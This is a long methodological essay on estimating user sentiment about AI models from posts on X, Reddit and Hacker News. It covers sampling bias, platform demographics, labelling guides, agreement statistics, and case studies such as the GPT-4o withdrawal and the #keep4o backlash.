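OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT for most users. Complaints filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Platformer reported that some people had lost a working routine and others had lost something closer to a friend. One post with 10,000 upvotes credited GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression. Many users called GPT-5 cold or robotic. VentureBeat quoted a user who was fond of GPT-4.5's cheerful paragraphs and complained of receiving a single sentence of "cut-and-dry corporate bs".

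Others thought GPT-5 was stupid. Those who complained on the first day may have been right about the answers they got but wrong to blame the model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 8 August that ChatGPT's router between models had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" on 7 August, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming a temporary fault, and Altman didn't say how much worse the answers were.

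The campaign to save GPT-4o used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used it between 6 and 14 August. Only 381 accounts wrote them, an average of nearly four each. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%).

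So part of the anger was about how OpenAI had withdrawn the old model, which isn't evidence of how well the new one answered. The same is true of a much larger collection of posts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Of roughly 57,400 classifiable posts, about 15% concerned experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% concerned trust in OpenAI and its response. Another 11% were about the campaign itself, and 10% were about users' rights and AI governance.

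Researchers have also measured how opinion on Reddit shifted at the launch, but the size of a shift doesn't show whether the complaints were accurate. A blind test is better evidence because it keeps existing loyalties from affecting the ratings. Surge AI, which supplies AI developers with human evaluations, paid 490 people to hold 850 conversations on personal topics, such as venting or sensitive life advice. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both answered each prompt, labeled "Model A" and "Model B" in random order. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated 9% a tie.

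Surge AI describes this as a clear preference, but with 850 conversations the margin of error on the five-point lead is more than six points. The detailed ratings are better evidence. Evaluators thought both models sounded robotic more than half the time, but GPT-4o clearly less often than GPT-5. They marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. OpenAI had set out to make GPT-5 less effusive and, according to VentureBeat, cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%.

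People who found GPT-5 colder were therefore describing a real difference, but people differed on whether colder was worse. One evaluator wanted practical advice and did not want GPT-4o's emotional padding, while another felt that reading GPT-4o's answer was like talking to a friend.

Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, dispute users' claims that newer models had lost warmth. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each. Average empathy scores were between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10, with no significant difference between the models. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). They conclude that users mistook these changes for a loss of empathy.

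However, the scores came from the study's own automated judge, and the newest model tested was GPT-5-mini, a smaller relative of the GPT-5 model people complained about in August. An answer can also acknowledge someone's feelings, as the scoring rules require, and still read stiffly. Surge AI's evaluators are therefore a better source on whether GPT-5 felt colder. The crisis scores are still useful because users are badly placed to report such differences. In a scenario about a child's self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

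Surge AI deliberately left out science, mathematics and advanced reasoning, so its test can't confirm or refute complaints that GPT-5 was worse at technical work. Benchmarks suggested that GPT-5 was better at it. On a set of real programming tasks, GPT-5 scored 74.9% and GPT-4o 30.8%, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also reported that an anonymous developer ran a public blind test, and a slight majority of the people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. Technical users often favoured GPT-5, while people who wanted emotional support or creative help often still chose GPT-4o. But participants chose whether to post their results, and the test left out GPT-5's reasoning mode.

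Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranks models using votes cast during ordinary chats, including some about coding. The version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning ranked near the top. The reasoning version ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, and it did not do significantly better on coding questions. Other benchmarks suggest the reverse order. Voters may dislike how the reasoning version writes, or may be unable to tell by reading whether a program works. The ranking doesn't include GPT-4o, and a vote on one chat reply is a poor test of the longer programming jobs for which OpenAI had optimised GPT-5. No one has tested whether programmers who missed GPT-4o had lost anything besides a familiar tool.

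### What star ratings suggest

Marketing researchers have had a similar argument about online reviews. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, which tests products in laboratories, and found little agreement. According to their university, CU Boulder (2016), the one of two products with the higher user rating did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ratings also did not predict resale prices, and many averages came from too few reviews to be informative.

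User ratings that identify the better model 57% of the time should change few people's minds. Suppose someone is 80% confident, based on benchmarks, that model B is better than model A, and user ratings then favour A. The odds on B fall from 4:1 to about 3:1 (4 × 43/57), so the person should still be about 75% confident in B. This assumes that the ratings and the benchmarks err independently.

In their replies, critics questioned whether laboratory scores were the right standard. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, were not surprised by the low correlation, partly because reviewers differ from one another and use products in different circumstances. Itamar Simonson asked whether objective performance even matters. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) responded in *Star wars* that it does, and that consumers trust average ratings much more than they should. But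 they agreed with another critic, Robert Kozinets, that they had covered only a small part of what consumers experience.

The critics' point is stronger for AI models. De Langhe and colleagues studied product categories where buyers broadly agree on what counts as better. Users of language models often don't agree, as the contests between GPT-5.1 and a smaller model showed, so their ratings can differ from a benchmark without anyone being mistaken. But de Langhe and colleagues also found that more expensive products got higher ratings, as one would expect from the placebo experiments, although expensive products may have real virtues that laboratories don't test.

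### Which reports deserve more weight

One invented post about an invented model, Larch 2, reads, "Larch 2 is so much smarter." Another reads, "I gave Larch 1 and Larch 2 the same ten database queries from work. Larch 1 got three right and Larch 2 got seven. Queries attached." The second user names the task, compares two models on it, and provides the queries so that anyone can check the result. The user also presumably knows the right answers.

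The difference in value can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users would post the vague sentence 60% of the time if Larch 2 were better and 50% of the time if it were not, because of launch excitement. Someone who was 50% confident that Larch 2 was better should then move to only 55% after reading the post. If a result like the second author's would turn up 60% of the time for a better model and 10% of the time otherwise, the same person should move to 86%. Litt's post about GPT-5 resembles the second kind, since a mathematician was judging mathematics.

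How reliable users are depends on what they are claiming as well as who they are. The programmers in METR's study were experts in their own projects and still misjudged how AI affected their speed. But anyone can report as well as an expert that an answer felt cold to them or that a usage limit interrupted their work. Users are usually least reliable about causes. When someone writes that the developer has secretly made a model worse, the bad answer they quote deserves more weight than their explanation for it.

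Giving more weight to detailed, checkable posts would skew the score towards programmers' concerns, because programmers can attach a failing test, while somebody who misses GPT-4o's warmth has little to attach. An analyst can limit this skew by weighing each report only against others on the same aspect of the model, so that a well-documented bug does not outweigh a complaint about tone.

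## Choosing the platform and the sample of posts

An analyst should first decide whose opinion the score will describe, then choose a platform where those people post, and then choose which of their posts to read. This order is best because a platform that suits one group of users can badly misrepresent another.

### Naming the population

The population is the group of people whose opinion the score should describe. It might be everyone who uses a model, the developers who pay for it, or AI specialists, and these groups can disagree. Suppose the invented model Larch 2 has 9.5 million ordinary users, of whom 70% are satisfied, and 500,000 developers, of whom 40% are satisfied. Overall, 68.5% are satisfied. If developers write 80% of the collected posts, and satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to post, only 46% of the posts will be favourable. That figure is 22.5 points too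 low for all users and six points too high for developers.

A usable definition also includes a period, a language and a rule on whether to count former users of the model. That rule matters because, in YouGov's American survey, ChatGPT's former users were far less satisfied than its current ones. "People who paid to use Larch 2 for programming in the past month and who post in English" is a narrow population, but an analyst can at least look for its members.

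### Who uses X, Reddit and Hacker News

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026. The table gives the percentage of each group who said they ever use X or Reddit.

| Group | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 25% |
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 40% |
| Aged 30–49 | 20% | 35% |
| Aged 50–64 | 17% | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 7% | 6% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
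| Women | 14% | 23% |
| High school or less | 14% | 12% |
| College graduates | 22% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | 19% | 32% |

College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who stopped at high school, while the gap on X is much smaller. The political balance on X also changes over time. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025), 24% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, whereas two years earlier Democrats had been more likely to use it. An analyst who tracks opinion of xAI's Grok on X over several years would therefore be sampling a changing group of users.

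The "ever use" figures include people who rarely visit. In 2025, only 10% of adults used X daily. Both sites also miss many AI users. In Pew's February survey, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT, so even if every Reddit user were among them, about two in five ChatGPT users would not be on Reddit.

A small share of users write most posts. According to Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults on Twitter use the site* (2023), 20% of American adults on the site wrote 98% of the group's tweets in the months after Elon Musk bought it. On average, a member of that fifth posted nearly 200 times as much as a member of the rest (98/20 ÷ 2/80 = 196), so a random sample of posts would come almost entirely from the most active users. These figures cover tweets on every subject and run only to April 2023, so the concentration among people who post about AI today could differ. An analyst can reduce the overrepresentation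 of frequent posters by choosing accounts at random and then reading a few posts from each.

X is nevertheless hard to avoid when studying specialists' opinions. Fischer and Mills (2026), in *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat*, describe a site where model releases, papers, demonstrations and technical arguments circulate before they reach other media. Researchers had formed a network there before Musk took over, and were already following one another when ChatGPT started a race among them in late 2022. Chinese researchers have since joined to reach readers abroad. But Fischer and Mills note that AI enthusiasts are a tiny subset of X's users. X is therefore a good place to find out what specialists think of a model, but a poor guide to the views of people in other occupations, such as accountants.

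Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, is closer to the population of working developers, but its posts skew negative. In *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, Dubach reports that nearly 65% of sampled posts were negative, and that negative posts averaged 35.6 points from readers, against 28 for all posts. Six sentiment models showed a negative skew, though their ratings of individual posts differed. The sample wasn't limited to posts about AI models, and the negative posts may have earned more points because controversial subjects attract both criticism and attention. Still, an AI model that programmers discuss mostly on Hacker News could look worse than an equally good one that people discuss elsewhere, so analysts should compare models within one site before they combine sites.

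### Search, panel or feed

A keyword search collects every post that contains a chosen word, such as "Larch". It finds people the analyst has never heard of. Its main weakness is that people often don't name what they are talking about. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, gathered 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI companies and their products, and their program found a recognised company or model in only 54% of them. Many of the others were presumably about something else, but people posting in a forum devoted to Claude also have little need to name it.

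Searches also return many irrelevant posts, partly because Gemini is also a constellation and Claude is also a first name. News events can add many more. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a thread on X about safety, and Fischer and Mills put the post's views at over 100 million. A search for "Anthropic" that week would probably have returned many angry or alarmed posts from people who had nothing to report about using its models.

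A panel is a fixed list of accounts whose posts the analyst reads week after week. One project that mapped the discussion of AI on Twitter shows how to build one. Its builder picked about 50 accounts by hand, looked up whom they followed, and repeated the step with the newly found accounts. Each account received an authority score that gave more weight to follows from influential accounts. The builder used a language model to check, from up to 1,000 tweets per account, that each account was mostly about AI. The builder then removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and downloaded about 400,000 tweets from roughly the top 740 accounts.

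This is a sensible way to find the people AI specialists listen to, as the project intended, but a poor way to find typical users. Someone who uses Claude all day and has 40 followers would never make the list. A different set of 50 starting accounts could also lead to a different community. An analyst who wants ordinary users could instead draw accounts at random from everyone who has posted a first-hand report about any model in the past year. That panel would still miss people who never post and people who start posting later.

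With a panel, unlike a search, the analyst knows who stayed silent. If 300 of 1,000 panel members complained about a model last month and 310 did this month, little has changed, even if the 310 wrote twice as many posts. But panel members can become less active. Pew Research Center found that about a fifth of the most active American tweeters in early 2022 were no longer among the most active after Musk bought Twitter, and that the original group's monthly output fell by around 25%. Posts about a model can therefore fall because members are posting less about everything. Adding some new accounts each quarter, and reporting old and new members separately for a while, keeps a panel usable.

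The third option is to read whatever a feed displays. A feed misses posts that the ranking system scores as unlikely to get a response, and the platform's owner, which may also sell a model, controls the ranking. Nobody can reproduce the sample either, since another reader would have seen different posts. Feeds are still useful for noticing a new nickname for a model or a complaint that the analyst's search terms don't cover.

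A panel is probably the best main sample for following opinion over time, with a keyword search to check for what the panel misses. A search may be the only choice for a model that came out yesterday, because few panel members will have tried it.

### What access costs

X sells data through its API, which lets programs request posts. It charges $0.005 for each post and $0.01 for each user record or entry in a list of followers, so 20,000 posts cost $100. The mapping project's 400,000 tweets would cost $2,000 at that rate, but its follower data could cost more. If each of the 740 accounts followed 1,000 others (an invented figure), downloading the lists would cost up to $7,400. X caps purchases at these rates at 3 million posts a month, or $15,000 worth, and anyone who needs more must use its Enterprise plan.

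Under the April 2026 terms, the low prices are meant for hobbyists, prototypes and applications with few users, and commercial uses still require the Enterprise plan (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). A company could therefore develop a sentiment score at the low prices but have to pay much more to sell it.

Reddit has stricter access rules, and its *Responsible Builder Policy* requires everyone, including researchers, to get explicit approval before using the API. According to Data365's *Reddit API Pricing 2026*, use by or for a business requires a contract at any volume, and academic research goes through a separate programme, Reddit for Researchers. Xpoz (2026) gives the commercial price as $0.24 per 1,000 calls, the rate Reddit set in 2023. Reddit publishes no price list, and Data365 and Xpoz both sell social-media data, so an analyst should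 ask Reddit for a quote before budgeting.

Reddit's technical limits affect the sample as well as the cost. Xpoz reports that free, non-commercial access allows 100 queries a minute but returns at most 1,000 items from any list, can't search by date, and can search posts but not comments. In a forum with 500 new posts a day, the list of newest posts would reach back only two days, so someone who decides in December to study a November launch would need an archive. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used public Reddit dumps, which were available for earlier years, to go back to October 2022. They read only the posts that open a discussion, so their results leave out opinions given in replies.

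### Deleted posts and people's privacy

Posts are not deleted at random. Rahimzadeh and colleagues first collected 849,603 Reddit posts, then excluded about 181,000, more than a fifth, because authors or moderators had removed them. Moderators might delete repetitive complaints about an outage, which hides real dissatisfaction. Authors might delete an angry post after finding that the mistake was theirs, which removes an error from the data. An analyst therefore can't assume which way the missing posts would have moved the score.

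A program that collects posts within minutes catches many that will be gone a month later, while one that reads an old archive finds only the posts that remain. Comparing fresh posts about a new model with the remaining posts about an old one could therefore show a difference where none exists. An analyst can avoid this by waiting the same time, say a week, before counting any post. Waiting also respects people who changed their minds about speaking in public. If a post is deleted later, the analyst should remove the stored text and keep only daily totals, which identify nobody. Rereading posts to check for deletions costs money on X, which charges again for a post read on another day, but X doesn't bill for automatic deletion notices.

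A public post can still embarrass its author when it reappears in a report. The Reddit user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression was writing for fellow users, not for their employer. Removing the username gives little protection, since anyone can paste the sentence into a search engine. A paraphrase is safer, provided the analyst searches for it to check that it doesn't lead back to the post. Quoting researchers and executives with attribution is usually fair when they comment on a launch under their own names. Quoting anyone else's exact words about health, work or family requires permission.

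### Working out which model a post is about

The analyst then has to match each sampled post to a model, which the names make difficult. GPT-4o and o4-mini are different models, but "4o" and "o4" are easy to confuse. People write "GPT4", "GPT-4" and "ChatGPT4" for the same model. A programmer who praises "Cursor" may mean the code editor, the Claude model inside it, or both.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues handled this with a list of 189 entries, each with up to four levels: company, family, generation and tier (the size or strength of a particular version). Llama 3.1 405B, for example, becomes Meta, Llama, 3.1 and 405B. A language model read each post and filled in only the levels that the author had stated. When the researchers checked 601 mentions in 397 posts by hand, they found that the language model had picked out 83% of the mentions exactly. It was much better at placing a mention on the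 list once it had found one, scoring at least 0.956 out of 1 on every level.

A list of model names goes out of date whenever a new model launches. The researchers took theirs from a November 2025 leaderboard, so it doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Someone also has to keep reading posts to find nicknames and add them by hand.

In the same study, only 7.6% of mentions named a full version, and 41.5% gave only the company. In the week after a launch, many users will still be on an older model because they have a free account or their employer hasn't switched, so someone who writes "Claude" may not mean the new one.

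In an invented example, 100 posts name Larch 2 in the week after its launch, 70 of them positive and 30 negative, for a net sentiment of +40. Another 300 posts say only "Larch", and 120 of those are positive and 180 negative, mostly from people on the free plan, which still runs Larch 1. If the analyst credits all 400 posts to Larch 2, the total is 190 positive and 210 negative, and complaints about Larch 1 pull Larch 2's net sentiment down to −5.

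Discarding the vague posts would also be a mistake, because people who write "Larch 2 Pro, high effort" are likely to be more technical than people who write "Larch". It is best to count each post at the most specific level it supports, so "Larch got worse" would count toward the Larch family's score but not toward any version's. Readers should know that the version scores will be based on fewer posts, probably written by more knowledgeable people.

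### How a small bias ruins a large sample

Even after the analyst has done all this, posters are not a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about 0.7 percentage points for reports from 20,000 different users, does not apply. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows how much this can matter.

Give every user of the model a number R, which is 1 if the sample includes them and 0 if it doesn't. Give every user another number G, which is 1 if they are satisfied and 0 if not. Let f be the share of all users in the sample. Then:

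**error = correlation between R and G × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of G**

The error is the average of G in the sample minus its average among all users. The correlation is positive if satisfied users are more likely than dissatisfied users to be in the sample, and negative if they are less likely. The standard deviation measures how divided users are, from zero when everyone agrees to 0.5 when half are satisfied.

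The sample average differs from the true average by the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The identity is exact and requires no assumption about why people post.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 10 million users, half of them satisfied, and 20,000 are sampled. The share sampled is 0.002, so (1 − f)/f is 499, and its square root is about 22.3. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 22.3 × 0.5 = 0.056, or 5.6 points. The sample will show 55.6% of users satisfied, even though the margin of error will be less than one point. Net sentiment will be off by twice as much, at about +11 instead of zero, because each point added to the satisfied share is also subtracted from the dissatisfied share.

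Meng also gives a formula for the size of an equally accurate random sample. It is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, here (1/499)/0.000025, or about 80. The 20,000 opinions the analyst collected are therefore about as informative as a random sample of 80 users who all answered.

Even a correlation as small as 0.005 means, in this example, that satisfied users are about 25% more likely to be in the sample than dissatisfied ones (22 in 10,000 against 18). Differences of that size must be common. Meng found a correlation of about the same strength, −0.005, for people who reported in a large survey that they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be about as informative as a random sample of 400. In the earlier example, where dissatisfied users were five times as likely to post, the correlation is much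 stronger, about −0.12, and the 18 posts are roughly as informative as one randomly chosen user.

Collecting more posts shrinks (1 − f)/f, but this helps only if the correlation stays the same. If the analyst doubles the sample to 40,000 users and satisfied users are still 25% more likely to appear in it, they will still make up 55.6% of the sample. The correlation will have risen to about 0.007, cancelling the gain from the larger sample.

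The analyst can't calculate the correlation from the posts, because everyone in the sample has an R of 1. Measuring it requires the true answer from another source, but the analyst can try out plausible values. Suppose 60% of posters are satisfied. If satisfied users are twice as likely to post as dissatisfied ones, only 43% of all users are satisfied, and if they are half as likely, 75% are. That range is wide, but it represents what the posts reveal more accurately than 60% give or take 0.7 points. The identity also assumes that every recorded opinion is genuine and correctly read, so jokes, advertising and labelling mistakes add further errors.

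### The vaccine surveys

In 2021, three surveys estimated how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared their estimates with the true figure, which public health officials knew because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted vaccinations.

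| Survey | Responses | Too high by, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its stated margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. By April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were less informative than 10 responses from a random sample. The CDC's count also had delays and errors, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by up to 10%.

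Recruitment explains much of the difference. Ipsos drew its panel from postal addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey reached only active Facebook users, and its weighting ignored education. This left people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues conclude that education and race account for part of the error but not all of it. An analyst of posts has a harder problem, because most accounts don't reveal the education, age or job needed to weight the sample.

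A biased score can also misstate changes and rankings. The large surveys' errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so they overstated the rise in vaccinations too. In March, they could hardly rank the states, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.26 between their rankings and the CDC's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By May, the correlations had improved to 0.78 and 0.74. Even comparing one forum with itself over time is therefore reliable only while the forum's bias stays about the same.

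Vaccination is also an easier case than sentiment because vaccinations were recorded, while no agency counts satisfied users of Claude. A small survey of randomly chosen users is the nearest substitute, and even 200 answers would be more useful than the 20,000 posts in the example above.

### A trust poll and a commentator's archive

xAI won a poll on X about which AI laboratory people trust most. That may be an accurate count of the votes, but xAI and X belong to the same owner, and the voters were people who use X, happened to see the poll and cared enough to respond. Nothing in the result shows how many of them had used Grok, let alone Claude or Gemini.

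Political polls on X, formerly Twitter, have been badly wrong. According to *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), Twitter polls about the 2020 presidential election showed Trump ahead of Joe Biden by 58% to 42% on average, but Trump actually got 46.8% of the vote and Biden 51.3%. The researchers found signs of bots, hyperactive users and questionable votes, and found that Twitter showed the public different vote counts from those it showed the people who posted the polls. They do see a use for such polls alongside proper surveys, because people who refuse to talk to pollsters may vote in a poll by someone they agree with. A trust poll on X could similarly help to explain what Grok's admirers like about xAI, if someone asked them for their reasons.

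One commentator scored about 4,000 mentions in their own posts. The usual formula would give a margin of error of about 1.5 points for 4,000 independent opinions, but these all come from one person. In Meng's formula, f is a share of users, so the sample size is one. Some posts may also mention a company because it was in the news that week, not because of how well its model worked. Such an archive can still show when a careful tester changed their mind, and after which release. An analyst could include that commentator in a panel, with the same weight as any other member.

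## Labelling first-hand opinion

Before a post can count towards a score, someone must record what its author thinks. Two careful readers will often record different things unless they follow the same written guide. The guide below has six questions, starting with those that rule posts out, so that labellers spend little time on irrelevant posts.

1. Is the post about a named model? Record the most specific name the author gives, whether that is a company, a family or a version. If there is none, stop.
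2. Does the author describe their own use of the model? Answer yes, no or unclear. If the answer is no, stop, because the post is not a first-hand report.
3. Which aspect does the author judge: ability, reliability, price and limits, personality, or the company? There may be several.
4. What is the author's stance on each aspect? A reported success or failure counts as a stance even if the author adds no opinion.
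5. Does the author compare the model with another one? Record which model, and which did better.
6. Does the author mention a concrete task or example? "It wrote my cover letter" counts, and "it's so much smarter" doesn't.

Labellers should also note any visible tie between the author and the developer, such as an employer named in the author's profile.

Here are six more invented posts about Larch 2, one of which compares it with an invented rival, Quill 5.

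1. "Great news, Larch 2 has translated my German contract into slightly different German."
2. "Larch 2 did my whole grant budget before lunch and then locked me out until six. I pay for this."
3. "So proud of this team! Larch 2 has run my inbox for a month and I'm never going back." (The author's profile says they work at Larch Labs.)
4. "Larch 2 fixed my spreadsheet in a minute and I'm still cancelling. Larch Labs gave money to that senator."
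5. "Moved our invoices from Larch 2 to Quill 5. Quill costs more but it doesn't make up customers."
6. "Larch 2 just found the mistake that ruins three years of my thesis data. I feel sick."

All six authors name a model and describe their own use of it, so the table covers the remaining questions.

| Post | Aspect and stance | Comparison | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| German contract | Ability: against | None | Translation |
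| Grant budget | Ability: for. Price and limits: against | None | Budgeting |
| Proud employee | Ability: for (works for the developer) | None | Email |
| Senator | Ability: for. Company: against | None | Spreadsheet |
| Invoices | Larch 2, ability: against. Quill 5, ability: for; price and limits: against | Quill 5 did better | Invoicing |
| Thesis data | Ability: for | None | Checking data |

An employee's post about their company's model may well be sincere, but the employee gains if people believe it, just as someone sharing a discount code does. The analyst should therefore label the post and leave it out of the main score.

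The post about the senator needs two labels because its author praises the model and rejects the company. If labellers could give only one label, most would probably choose "against", and Larch 2 would lose a point because of a donation. If the author had written only about the donation, the post would not be a first-hand report. The grant writer also holds two opinions, and Larch Labs would want to know both, since a more capable model would not fix the lockout. Star ratings lose this kind of detail. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of 17,012 app-store reviews, points out that a five-star review may contain a specific complaint.

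### Why tone and stance come apart

People have feelings about their situation as well as about the tool. The student feels sick about the thesis data, not about Larch 2, which did its job. Sarcasm produces the opposite mismatch, where cheerful words express a negative opinion, as in the example about the German contract.

The word "sentiment" blurs this difference. Burnham (2024) notes in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* that people have used it to mean emotion, opinion, market movements or a general good–bad dimension. A language model asked only for "sentiment" could therefore report any of these. The prompt in *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026), a study of tweets about crises, instead lists rules to apply in order. The first labels a tweet negative if it conveys complaint, fear, loss or harm. That rule makes sense for tweets about evacuations, but it would count the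 thesis post against Larch 2.

Naming the target in the prompt is better. *VISTA* (2026) had GPT-5.2 rate only the sentiment toward one named entity and ignore the overall tone. On 100 texts written by AI models, its positive and negative labels matched human annotators' labels 91.5% of the time, and most disagreements were about borderline texts. Social-media posts are probably harder to label because they are shorter and more ironic.

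Naming the target matters most when a post mentions several. *Performance Comparison of Crowdworkers and NLP Tools on Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) covers 1,000 tweets about four American presidential candidates. Crowd workers correctly identified the sentiment toward each candidate 74.7% of the time, while the best of three automatic tools was correct 44.2% of the time. Today's language models should do better than those tools, but only if they are prompted to label the stance toward each model mentioned separately. A single label of "mixed" for the invoices post would hide its author's preference for Quill 5's work.

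### Telling use from mention

Drug-safety researchers have long had to separate reports of personal experience from mere mentions. *Enhancing Seasonal Influenza Surveillance* explains that a person can name a drug in a tweet without taking it, so anyone counting its users should first find the tweets that indicate use.

The labelling rules in *Twitter Analysis of the Nonmedical Use and Side Effects of Methylphenidate*, a study of tweets about a drug for attention disorders, apply almost unchanged to posts about AI models. Two annotators sorted 6,860 tweets and set aside song lyrics, humour, news, study results and other people's experiences. When a short tweet left them unsure how its author used the drug, they checked the thread or the author's past tweets. An analyst can do the same with a post like "it's doing it again", since the author's previous post may name the model.

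*Detecting Personal Medication Intake in Twitter via Domain Attention-Based RNN* describes a task with three categories: definite intake, possible intake and no intake. Someone who calls Benadryl and Tylenol "the only things saving me at night" has taken them, but someone who would love to pump Motrin and caffeine into their veins may not have. The "unclear" answer in the labelling guide is likewise for posts that don't show whether the author has used the model. For example, the author of "I'd trust Larch 2 with my taxes" is praising the model but may never have tried it.

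Some posts describe a real experience that someone else had. *Leveraging graph topology and semantic context for pharmacovigilance through twitter-streams* gives the example "My husband was prescribed Lipitor", and another in which a husband drinks and the poster gets a headache. The equivalent for AI might be "My boss uses Larch 2 and I spend my evenings fixing the reports." This poster has good reason to complain but hasn't described using the model.

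Programs can find personal disclosures fairly well. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) reports a test of how well GPT-4.1 finds personal disclosures about mental health in tweets. Two people labelled 200 tweets and agreed on 192, which became the reference set. On these, GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.92, a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.88.

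Precision is the share of posts marked as first-hand that are first-hand, and recall is the share of first-hand posts that the labeller found. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here precision is 0.92 and recall is 0.85, so F1 is 0.88. A labeller that marked every post as first-hand would have perfect recall, but a low F1 if first-hand posts were rare.

The figures for GPT-4.1 are probably a little too high, because the test excluded the eight tweets on which the annotators disagreed. Precision also depends on how common first-hand posts are. A hypothetical labeller with the same precision and recall, tested on 100 first-hand posts and 100 others, would find 85 of the first-hand posts and wrongly accept about 7.4% of the others. If a keyword search returned 100 first-hand posts and 900 others, the labeller would still find 85 but would wrongly accept about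 67, and its precision would drop to 0.56. An analyst should therefore test a labeller on posts from the same search used for the score.

### How often people agree

If people can't agree on a label, it is hard to say whether a program got it right. The obvious measure is the share of posts to which two people gave the same label, but some of those matches are luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

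**kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

In a hypothetical example, two people label the same 100 posts. They agree that 5 are first-hand and 85 are not, and each marks a different 5 of the remaining 10 as first-hand. They therefore agree on 90% of the posts. But each person marks 10% as first-hand, so labelling at random at those rates would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

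Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two people. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, also works when some labels are missing, and it can weight near misses less heavily than complete contradictions. One version squares the distance between labels, so on a seven-level scale, confusing "strong negative" with "negative" counts as a disagreement of 1, while confusing it with "strong positive" counts as 36.

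Agreement between labellers can be low even on ordinary tweets. For WS-DL's *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), a blog post by a web-science researcher, six people labelled 100 tweets about safety in a South African township as positive, negative or neutral. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.385, which is only fair agreement by the usual convention (0.21 to 0.40). Substantial agreement is 0.61 to 0.80.

One of the six raters, Rater 2, accounts for much of the disagreement. Rater 2's kappas with the other five average 0.26, while the other five average 0.45 with one another. Rater 2 seems to have differed from them mainly over what counts as negative, because Rater 2's average kappa was 0.44 for separating positive tweets from the rest but only 0.24 for separating negative ones. In a case like this, the analyst should ask the rater which rule they were following before concluding that the tweets are unclear.

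WS-DL also tested three automatic tools against the majority vote of the six people. A RoBERTa language model trained on tweets had a kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.40 for VADER and 0.37 for TextBlob, which rely on word lists and fixed rules. A majority vote cancels out individual quirks and is easier to match than a single rater, which may be why RoBERTa seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other. Against individual raters, RoBERTa's kappas ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), comparing language models with the majority of three human coders, instead of with each coder, raised alpha by 0.08 on average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, which holds out one person and tests whether that person or the program comes closer to the others.

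### Why fewer categories help

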